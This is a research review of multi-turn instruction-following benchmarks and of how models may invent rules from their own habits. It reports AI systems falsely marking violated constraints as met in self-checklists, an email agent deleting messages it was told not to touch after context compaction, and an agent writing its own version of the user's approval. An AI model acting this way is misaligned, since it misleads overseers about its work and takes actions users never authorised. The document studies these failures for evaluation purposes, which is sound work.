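DriftBench, a benchmark from April 2026, measures restatement and obedience in the same conversations. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, wrote 38 research briefs in 24 scientific fields. Each contained an objective, five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources, and three to five banned moves. Seven models turned the briefs into research proposals under four conditions, in 2,116 runs:

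- In the single-shot condition, the model wrote one proposal.
- In the neutral condition, the conversation lasted six turns and the user kept saying "Continue."
- In the pressure condition, the user instead pushed for more, with messages such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component."
- The checkpointed condition applied the same pressure but had the model go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns.

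After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to restate the objective, constraints and banned moves word for word. The answers never entered the main conversation. A judge model then scored the final proposal from 0 to 4 for adherence, where 4 meant it respected every hard constraint. A run counted as "knows but violates" if the last restatement was at least 80% accurate and the proposal scored below 4.

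The restatements were almost perfect. Every run passed the 80% mark unless an output limit cut the restatement short, and the shortened ones also passed when Kruthof repeated them with a higher limit. The proposals were much less faithful to the constraints. The table shows how often each model could restate its constraints but violated them under pressure, according to two judges.

| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
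|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The choice of judge matters so much because most runs are close to the cutoff. Under pressure, 84.5% of the adherence scores were 3 or 4, and GPT-5.4 scored the same runs about half a point lower than Opus. Both judges ranked GPT-5.4 first, but they disagreed about which model was worst. The effect of pressure is more certain than the rates, because the two judges' estimates of how much adherence changed between the single-shot and pressure conditions differed by at most 0.18 points for every model.

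The percentages also overstate how serious most of the violations were. A run fails if even one constraint is stretched, and under Opus 91% of the failing runs scored 3, which meant a stretch and not an outright breach. Llama failed 93.4% of its runs but only 15.2% of its individual constraints. However, when human raters and a judge model checked the same 486 constraints, the humans found 61 stretched or violated and the judge found 26.

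Going back over the brief helped only some models. It lowered Qwen3's rate from 55.4% to 36.0% but left Llama's at 92.1%. The models' own checks didn't help find violations. Kruthof's prompts asked for a checklist of constraints with the final proposal, and the judge found 282 cases in which one of five commercial models had stretched or violated a constraint. In up to 229 of those cases, the model included that constraint in its checklist. It marked the constraint as met in 223 of them and never flagged a problem.

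A small follow-up on coding tasks shows why a baseline is useful. Flash-Lite's knows-but-violates rate under pressure was 80%, close to its rate on research proposals. But it also broke constraints in 19 of 20 single-shot runs on the same coding tasks, so pressure is very unlikely to have been the cause.

### What restatement can show without controls

The brief stays in the context during every DriftBench probe, so, as Kruthof notes, the probe tests whether the model can find and repeat the constraints, not whether it remembers them. When a proposal breaks a constraint, the model can't work out the constraint from the proposal. For example, a plan that overspends doesn't reveal the correct budget. If the model still states the constraint correctly, that is good evidence that it is reading the rule's words, either in the brief or in a checklist that repeats them. Runs where the proposal complies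 are ambiguous because the model could get the same answer from the brief or the proposal.

All four DriftBench conditions begin with a brief that contains constraints, and the probe presupposes them, so the benchmark can measure hits but not false alarms. A pattern-only version could give the model an objective with no constraints, then five scripted proposals that all happen to use 40 participants, and then ask for the hard constraints. If the model answered "exactly 40 participants", it would have invented a rule.

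Invented rules probably don't inflate DriftBench's recall scores much, since a model would struggle to reconstruct a whole list of specific constraints from its proposals alone. But without the controls, nobody knows how many extra constraints a model would report when the brief gives it fewer or none.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) also doesn't test what models report when they have been given no rule. The study gave seven models one lasting rule per conversation and tested obedience and recall in separate copies of the conversation. The recall question told the model to "list all active instructions or constraints you have been given". In 70 of 79 failures, the model could state the rule it had broken, although Gemini 3.1 Pro alone accounted for 47 of the failures.

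In a smaller check by Zhu and Yuan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse in 6 of 10 cases, obeying a rule but not stating it. This could mean that a habit had taken over from the rule, but there are other explanations. In one case Claude gave the word count in brackets as required but refused to state the constraint in the other copy, so it may have been keeping the rule private.

### SEQUOR: rules over fifty turns

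Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (May 2026) tested compliance over much longer conversations in their benchmark, *SEQUOR*. They collected 1,446 rules about form and style from real chats, such as "Don't use the word 'and'" and "Present facts in bullet point form." They built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which a simulated user asks questions that fit an invented person's day. An open model, GPT-oss-120B, judged every reply, and a reply passed only if it followed every rule in force.

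The table gives the average change in the success rate of eleven models between the first and last turns. "Add" and "Replace" also had versions with a change every five turns.

| Condition | What the user does | Change, in points | Does it separate the rule from the habit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Gives one rule at the start | −26 | No |
| Tuples | Gives three rules at the start | −38 | No |
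| Add | Adds a rule every ten turns, up to three | −65 | Only for a newly added rule |
| Replace | Cancels the old rule and gives a new one every ten turns | −23 | Yes, just after each change |
| Everything | Adds or replaces rules at random points | −27 | Sometimes |

In the Single condition, following the rule and copying earlier compliant replies produce the same behaviour, so a successful reply could come from either. Success rates still fell, so accumulating compliant replies doesn't keep a model following the rule indefinitely. Once a model breaks the rule, its history includes that mistake, and copying from the history can lead it to break the rule again. The score doesn't show whether a model has stopped using the rule or is repeating its own mistakes.

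A newly added rule briefly has no examples in the conversation, while the older rules have at least ten turns' worth. The overall score doesn't show this difference because it requires a reply to follow all the rules at once. The judge assessed each rule separately, so Canaverde and colleagues could rescore the replies by the age of each rule.

Replacing a rule most clearly shows whether a model is following the rule's wording or copying its own earlier replies. A typical message reads, "Forget all constraints provided earlier. From now on, follow only this one". The history then contains examples of the old rule only, so a model that satisfies the new one is almost certainly using its wording. The average success rate returned to its first-turn level after each replacement, which is good evidence that these models do read new rules. After one reply, the history also contains an example of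 the new rule, so later replies are weaker evidence. Success then declined faster than it had after the first rule. The models may have been returning to the old rule, but the longer conversation may also explain the decline.

In SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues scored only the rules in force, so they didn't measure whether models kept following cancelled ones. If the user replaces "Present facts in bullet point form" with "Include humor and irony", a funny reply in bullets passes whether the model chose bullets afresh or was still following the cancelled rule. They also didn't ask the models to state their rules, so SEQUOR has no data on invented rules.

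*ComplexIF* (2026), a newer benchmark with shorter conversations, found no detectable effect of length between four and ten turns. Models also broke early rules no more often than recent ones. An early rule is further back in the context, which may weaken its influence, but the model has also followed it in more replies, which may strengthen it. These effects could cancel out, so the result doesn't rule out either one.

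### Crossing the rule with the pattern

A better test would vary the rule and the pattern independently. The tester writes several versions of one conversation and makes two copies of each. In one copy the model answers another gardening question, and in the other it answers a neutral question about whether anyone has set rules for it.

| Version | Earlier replies | Last message about format | What it isolates |
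|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and pattern | Three bullets | "Three bullets, please" | Nothing by itself, because this is the usual test |
| Rule only | Mixed formats | "Three bullets, please" | The effect of the rule's words |
| Pattern only | Three bullets | None | The effect of the habit, and false alarms |
| Neither | Mixed formats | None | How often the model uses or reports three bullets anyway |
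| Conflict | Three bullets | "Two paragraphs, please" | Whether words or habit win |
| Withdrawn rule | Three bullets, after a request for them | "You can forget the three-bullet rule" | Whether the old rule still has an effect |

The request comes just before the test question wherever possible, so that the distance between them doesn't vary along with the pattern. Testing whether the model still follows a rule after a long conversation requires putting the request first, but then a history in mixed formats would show the assistant disobeying from the start. The tester can avoid this by replacing the assistant's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* did this with real conversations and found that the quality of later replies mostly didn't drop.

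The conflict version gives the most information from a single conversation because the rule and the habit call for different answers. Camassa and Shiller used this design to study behaviour. If the tester also asks the model about its rules, a model that answers "You asked for two paragraphs" has read the request, while one that answers "You asked for three bullets" has reported the pattern as a request. In both cases, the model's next reply could use either format, so the tester should score that reply separately from the answer about rules.

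A withdrawn rule is harder to score because "You can forget the three-bullet rule" permits other formats without forbidding bullets, so another three-bullet answer isn't a violation. The tester should compare how often three-bullet answers appear after the withdrawal and in the pattern-only version. If they are equally common in both, only a habit remains. If they are more common after the withdrawal, the old request probably still has some influence, and if they are rarer, the withdrawal has weakened the habit. A report that "You want three bullets" is now false, even though the context still contains the request. A tester checking where a reported rule came from therefore also has to check whether a later message cancelled it.

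Existing results on withdrawn rules vary. When Zhu and Yuan's users cancelled or changed a rule, the models followed the old one in only 1 of 35 cases. In *StateWise*, an 8-billion-parameter model acted on withdrawn rules in 11% of later turns. *Dead text or binding clause?*, also at the 8-billion-parameter scale, found that relapses became much more common as the number of rules grew, and that they began as soon as the user withdrew a rule. These immediate relapses are evidence that a slowly growing habit isn't the whole explanation, although the paper names copying from the context as a possible mechanism.

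### False rules and lucky guesses

When a model lists its rules freely, there is no fixed number of chances to make a mistake. A recognition test provides one. The tester names a rule, asks "Has anyone given you this rule?" and repeats this for other rules in fresh copies of the conversation. For the gardening assistant, the list could include:

- a real rule, such as "Don't discuss prices";
- a false rule that fits the pattern, such as "Use three bullets";
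- a false rule that fits nothing in the conversation, such as "Avoid Latin plant names", when the answers are full of them.

A model that accepts both false rules may tend to say yes. If it accepts the rule about bullets much more often than the one about Latin names, the pattern is the more likely cause. *Phantom Guardrails* suggests also including patterns that nobody would ask for, such as an even number of commas in every answer. If the model invents a rule about bullets but not about commas, it may be drawing on its knowledge of what users usually want.

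A compliance test has to allow for replies that meet a rule by chance, and Canaverde and colleagues did this when they chose their rules. They had four small models answer 100 tasks with no rule in the prompt, and kept a rule only if each of three judges found that at least 70% of the replies broke it. That removes rules such as "Answer in proper English", but a rule that 30% of ordinary replies meet could still pass. The check also used single questions with no conversation history, so it doesn't show how often a model would meet the rule after five replies that followed it.

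A simple correction rescales the score so that 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect compliance:

corrected score = (observed rate − baseline rate) ÷ (1 − baseline rate)

In the hypothetical table of compliance rates above, the model wrote three bullets 95% of the time when given both the request and the pattern. The corrected score is 0.94 if the baseline is the 20% rate from the "neither" version, and it measures how far the request and the pattern together move the model from its default. With the 90% pattern-only rate as the baseline, the score drops to 0.50, which means the request fixes half of the cases in which the pattern alone would have failed.

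The choice of baseline also changed the conclusion of a study of trained-in rules. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes without ever stating the ban. Agarwal then used the model's internal activity to predict which of these ingredients it would leave out. The best predictions were right 83.8% of the time, only 6.4 percentage points better than the 77.4% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient.

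Agarwal's model also shows why the test needs a version with neither a rule in the prompt nor a pattern in earlier replies to copy. In that version, training raised the share of answers that avoided all five ingredients from 4% to about 90%. Yet when asked which usual ingredients it would avoid, the model named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average. Without this version of the test, a tester who put the ban in the prompt would attribute the effect of training to the prompt.

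### Models that notice the script

Most of these versions need a scripted history, and a model may notice that it didn't write the replies. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards whether it had written all the earlier text, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their form, and never flagged text that it had written. Some more explicit ways of asking raised the rate to as high as 95%.

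Models rarely mention such suspicions unprompted. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had 14 models continue a conversation in which a reply had been replaced, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on it. But a model can return to its usual behaviour without comment. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, as in a scripted history, Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference without flagging the insertion in 28% of cases, and flagged the insertion but went along with it in 4%.

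This could distort a pattern-only control in either direction. A model that drifts back to its usual format makes the pattern look weaker than it would be in a real conversation. A model that identifies the replies as possibly planted might also infer that someone wants it to copy them, and so report a rule. Neither effect has been measured for formats. Style mismatch mainly affected whether models flagged an insertion, and preference mismatch mainly affected whether they returned to their own answer. A three-bullet script may therefore cause little distortion in a model that already tends to use bullets.

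The tester can reduce the problem by having the model write the history itself. The user asks for three bullets and the model answers five questions. The tester then deletes only the request to make the pattern-only version, so both versions contain identical replies in the model's own style. The tester has to discard any reply that mentions the request, such as "Here are your three points", because it would leave a trace of the rule in the control. The tester also has to check for hidden formatting. In one of the study's set-ups, the testing software had added invisible tags to some replies, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that the text wasn't its own.

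### If the user cares only about the behaviour

The gardener wanted three bullets and got three bullets. Whether the model followed the request or copied its earlier answers doesn't matter to the user if the rule stays in force, the history stays in the context and every question calls for the same format. A company that wants a model for short conversations in a fixed format can reasonably choose one by its compliance score.

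How a model gets its score matters once the rule changes. While the gardener wants three bullets, two models might get the same 95% score, one by reading the request and the other by copying the format of its earlier replies. When the gardener withdraws the request, the first can adapt at once, but the second may keep writing bullets and claim that the gardener still wants them.

The two models can also behave differently when software trims the conversation. Removing only the old replies takes away the examples that one model relied on copying, while removing only the request takes away the rule that the other relied on reading.

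A model can't rely on habit to keep a rule that seldom applies. Suppose the gardener begins with "If I ever mention my dog, warn me about toxic plants", and the next twenty questions are about vegetables. Those twenty answers contain no warnings to copy, so when the dog comes up, only the original request can prompt one. Zhu and Yuan found that conditional rules like this one were the hardest for models to keep. That fits the idea that habit helps models keep other rules, but conditional rules may also just be harder to apply.

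## Do written rule lists, reminders or training prevent the error?

A developer might try to prevent invented rules by having the model list its current rules before each reply, since a habit that nobody asked for should not appear on the list. No published study tests this directly. The closest, *StateWise* (October 2026), tests whether small models can keep track of rules that a user adds, changes and withdraws, and the models did worse when they wrote the list.

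### When the model writes the list

The test conversations ran for four to eight turns. A scripted user could add a rule, such as an 80-word limit, and then change it, withdraw it, or ask about something else and come back. At most three rules applied at once, and short programs checked every reply. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B through 240 of these conversations twice, once normally and once with an instruction to begin each reply by listing the active and withdrawn rules.

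With the list, the model followed 59% of active rules, down from 79%. It obeyed withdrawn rules 16% of the time, up from 11%, and completed 9% of conversations without a mistake, down from 28%. Only 0.3% of the lists matched the true list. The model left rules out, confused one type with another and added rules drawn from the content of the task.

The 0.3% is so low partly because the model always left the list of withdrawn rules empty. After the first change or withdrawal, its list was therefore wrong even if it had every active rule right. The study doesn't report how many lists contained an added rule. The fall in compliance is harder to explain, but it may have happened because the model wrote its reply directly after its own faulty list, which made a missing rule easier to overlook and an added one easier to follow. If the gardening assistant listed "three bullets per answer" among its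 rules, for example, it would turn a habit into a written rule just before its next answer.

### Training improved the lists but not the behaviour

The researchers then trained the model to write the list and to answer with it in view. They ran the model on new conversations and kept only the turns where the list was exactly right, the reply followed every active rule and no withdrawn rule came back. A final stage used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies to the same message. Here the worse reply usually obeyed a withdrawn rule.

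The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Familiar" conversations used only the 12 rule types from training, and "mixed" ones added six new types. The last two rows show the untrained model with a list supplied by outside software.

| Version | Exact lists, familiar | Withdrawn rules obeyed, familiar | Withdrawn rules obeyed, mixed | Active rules followed, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no list | n/a | 11.0% | 13.0% | 79.9% |
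| Trained on lists and replies | 91.6% | 25.8% | 24.6% | 85.3% |
| After preference training | 89.3% | 4.2% | 9.4% | 83.4% |
| Outside list, active rules only | n/a | 8.4% | 14.8% | 87.7% |
| Outside list, also naming withdrawn rules | n/a | 33.3% | 38.0% | 87.1% |

After the first two stages, the model wrote an exactly correct list on about 92% of familiar turns, so at most about 8% of those lists can have contained an invented rule. When the new types were mixed in, only 51% of its lists were exactly correct. But on familiar conversations, the model obeyed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before training. For example, it could correctly list "three bullets" as withdrawn and then write three bullets.

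Listing a rule's status is a different task from acting on it. The list requires the model to find the message that withdrew the rule and record the change, but when the model writes a reply, that change also has to outweigh everything that favours the old format, including the model's own earlier replies. The first two training stages used only good replies, which taught the model to obey rules in general but apparently also made it harder for it to stop following withdrawn ones.

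Preference training on 931 pairs of replies, which gave the model examples of what to avoid, lowered the error rate to 4% on familiar conversations and 9% on mixed ones, but did not make the lists more accurate. Swapping the labels on half of the pairs removed the benefit. Pairs that only contrasted following an active rule with breaking it raised the rate to 28% on mixed conversations.

In a second training run, Llama's advantage over its untrained version on mixed conversations was too small to be certain. Qwen2.5-7B, the other model in the study, didn't become more likely to obey withdrawn rules after the first two stages, though preference training still helped it. The trained Llama's score on a standard benchmark of single instructions fell from 72.5% to 66.0%.

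These are small models, and larger ones may not need this repair. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, two stronger models never obeyed a withdrawn rule in about 600 replies each. But larger models can also state a rule and fail to follow it, as Kruthof found with GPT-5.4. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, tested four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on problems with accumulating constraints. After structured feedback, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were answers that broke an earlier commitment even though the recorded commitments were still consistent, so checking the record alone would have missed them.

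None of this training covers rules that nobody stated. Every *StateWise* conversation opens with at least one real rule, and Zhou and colleagues trained models to acknowledge real influences but included no imaginary requests. The preference method could easily be adapted to cover them, though nobody seems to have tried. If a conversation contained five three-bullet answers and no request for that format, the better reply would be "My earlier answers had three bullets" and the worse one "You asked for three bullets."

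### When outside software keeps the list

In the last two rows of the table, software put the list before every user message. It compiled the list from the conversation's script, so the list was always correct. A list of only the active rules helped the model follow them but made no clear difference to how often it obeyed withdrawn rules in mixed conversations.

When the list also named the withdrawn rules, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, that rate was 38%, compared with 13% without a list. The researchers think this happened because any prominent mention of a rule makes a small model more likely to follow it, even when the model is told not to. That fits the earlier finding that models tend to repeat whatever is in their context. But naming the withdrawn rules did no detectable harm when a trained model wrote its own list.

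By contrast, the one-sentence note about a withdrawn rule in *Dead text or binding clause?* helped. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote code after a user had asked for several extra functions and then cancelled one. The cancelled function appeared in 13.5% of replies without the note and 8.7% with it. Listing only the active requirements worked best, and with that list no cancelled function appeared in 2,968 replies across the study's main test. However, 7% to 11% of the replies in that test weren't readable as code.

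Differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. One used a single note about a single function, while the other repeated a whole list at every turn. The coding conversations also contained no earlier replies from the model, so it had no previous behavior to repeat. For a small model, leaving withdrawn rules off the list seems safer.

The coding study also includes a reply in which the model correctly reported an instruction but did not follow it. The model still defined the cancelled function and added the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction".

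Both studies relied on lists that were correct by design. In a real conversation, someone or something has to decide what goes on the list. If a model makes that decision and mistakes a habit for a request, the software will repeat the invented rule at every turn.

### How a summary can make an invented rule look real

When a conversation gets too long, many systems replace the older part with a short summary, a step called context compaction. The summary can put into writing what was previously only a habit of the model.

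Suppose the gardener has received forty answers with three bullets each and has never mentioned format. The software now prompts the model for a summary. One widely available summary prompt, used by the open-source agent OpenClaw, includes a heading for "Constraints & Preferences", under which the model is supposed to list any that the user mentioned, or write "(none)". The model should write "(none)" here, but it writes, "User wants three bullets per answer." The software deletes the forty answers and continues from the summary.

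The gardener then asks, "Did I ask for bullets?" and the model replies, "Yes, you wanted three per answer." A tester who searches the current context will find a sentence that states the rule. An influence test may also seem to confirm the rule, because deleting that sentence could well change the format.

A strict origin check would still reject the sentence if it is correctly labeled as the model's. But if the software inserts the summary as a user message or adds it to the system prompt, the sentence appears to come from someone entitled to set rules. Once the original messages are gone, nobody can show otherwise. The tester therefore needs an unaltered copy of the whole conversation and has to trace each rule in a summary back to a message in that copy.

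How often summaries add rules is unknown. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied the opposite failure, in which summaries lose real rules. They inserted rules such as "Reply in bullet points only, no paragraphs" into long conversations and agent logs, then had various systems compress them. On average, 17% of the rules survived, though GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting and 7% in another.

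The simplest method kept only the five most recent turns and lost almost every rule given at the start. A real request for three bullets would be lost in the same way, leaving only the pattern of three-bullet replies.

In the same study, a user asked an email agent to suggest messages to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of 100, although the user had given no permission beyond phrases such as "Keep going". In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had omitted the restriction.

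One summary wrongly described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions, and this led to ten deletions. It's the closest thing in the study to an invented rule entering a summary, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted only whether real rules stayed in the summaries and whether models obeyed them, not how often summaries added rules.

Their remedy was a separate small model that reads each user message, extracts any lasting instruction and stores it with a short supporting quotation. It kept 90% to 95% of the rules. Its prompt includes sensible precautions against invented rules: it states that most messages contain no lasting instruction, excludes doubtful cases, and allows the assistant's replies to be used only to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward". These precautions should prevent the three-bullet habit from being stored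 as a rule, but the researchers don't report how many false entries were stored.

### Stored instructions and long-term memory

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that picks out lasting instructions from user messages and puts them at the front of every later prompt. The software retrieves other parts of the conversation only when they seem relevant to the current question. It scored 8.18 for following instructions with the separate instruction store and 1.95 without it. A model that simply received the full history scored 5.76.

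A very small model, helped by some fixed rules, decides what to store. On 418 test messages it found 34 of the 38 lasting instructions, but it also stored 21 messages that weren't, so over a third of its 55 entries were wrong. A typical error would be to store "Summarize this article in 200 words" as if it applied to every future answer.

Hong and colleagues conclude that missing a real instruction does much more harm than storing a false one. Withholding the real instructions cut the score to about 2.0, while storing one ordinary message as an instruction lowered it only to about 7.7. But the score measures whether replies follow the real instruction, so it might not change even if a false 200-word limit shortened every later answer. They also tested only one false entry, and the update they describe adds instructions without removing any.

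This error starts with something the user really wrote and gets its scope wrong. The system doesn't look for instructions in the assistant's replies, so the test can't show how often a habit would be saved in the store.

False entries matter more when memory lasts across conversations, because they can come back months later. In *MemGuard*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined cases where systems with such memory answered a question although the conversation didn't contain the answer. They traced 97.7% of these errors to the writing stage, when the system stored unsupported or overgeneralised entries. In their example, a remark that a friend felt better after taking ibuprofen becomes a general claim that ibuprofen works for headaches.

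Ha and colleagues propose storing facts, events and rules of behaviour separately. This improved results on *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for fabrications in memory systems, but the improvement concerns facts about users. Sorting by type also wouldn't stop an invented rule, because "three bullets per answer" would be stored as a rule of behaviour whether the user said it or the model guessed it. The entry would need a second label recording whether it came from the user or the model.

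### What a reminder can show

Repeating a rule often helps a model follow it. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite a passage under fixed rules, including exactly three bullets, a formal tone and a word limit, while the user pushed for a more conversational style. In their printed example, Llama-3.1-8B kept the three bullets throughout but exceeded the 130-word limit, writing 170 words and then 160. After a reminder, it wrote 125 words.

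They also had three models play customers with a fixed goal and reminded them of it twice. A judge model's average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. The models' word probabilities also moved 6–12% closer to those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. But for Llama-3.1-70B, the level at which this gap was expected to settle rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

A reminder restates the rule, so a model that then obeys may have remembered the rule all along or may have just read it again in the reminder. To find out whether the model had kept track of the rule, a tester has to ask about it in a copy of the conversation before giving the reminder. A false reminder would be a useful comparison. If "Remember, I asked for two paragraphs" works just as well when the user never asked for them, obeying a reminder is not evidence that the model had kept track of the rule.

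Reminders can also fail. Repeating the restriction to the email agent after compaction only reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100.

A reminder can also make an invented rule real. Suppose a developer asks the gardening assistant for its rules, gets "three bullets per answer" and pastes the reply into the system prompt to keep the model consistent. The rule is now genuine because the developer has stated it, and the developer may never learn that the gardener didn't want it.

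### Practices worth trying

Four simple practices might reduce invented rules. None has been tested for that purpose, so the case for them rests on related results and reasoning.

The easiest remedy is to let the model answer that no rule was given. A neutral question already allows this, and a summary prompt can allow it by offering "(none)". In the board-game experiment described earlier, false alarms disappeared once the instructions stopped implying that something had gone wrong. The model may give this answer too often and miss real rules, so a developer should test the prompt on both conversations that contain a rule and pattern-only controls.

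Listing inferred rules separately from stated ones would preserve a useful guess without presenting it as an order. The gardening assistant could record "three bullets: my habit, not requested". But if naming a withdrawn rule makes a small model obey it, as the *StateWise* result suggests, naming a habit might strengthen the habit, even under a heading that says it isn't binding. It may be better for the software to keep the list of inferred rules out of the model's context until someone needs it.

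The model could also ask the user, "Would you like three bullets from now on?" before a habit becomes binding. If the gardener agrees, the rule is real and later reports of it will be true. Asking about every habit would be tiresome, and in the block-building game two models already asked many needless questions. It makes sense to ask when the software is about to save a preference to a summary or to memory. The software then has to wait for the user's answer. In one failed session, the email agent asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time, eventually removing eight emails. In another, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval.

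Asking the model for the exact words behind each rule, and who wrote them, seems the best practice to try first, because ordinary software can check the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a similar check when they collected real restrictions from software projects. A script rejected any extracted rule that didn't appear word for word in the source and sent it back to the model. To catch an invented rule, the check has to skip summaries, memory entries and the model's own replies. Even then, it would accept a real quotation that doesn't support the rule, such as "These are great, keep going" offered as proof that the gardener wanted three bullets.
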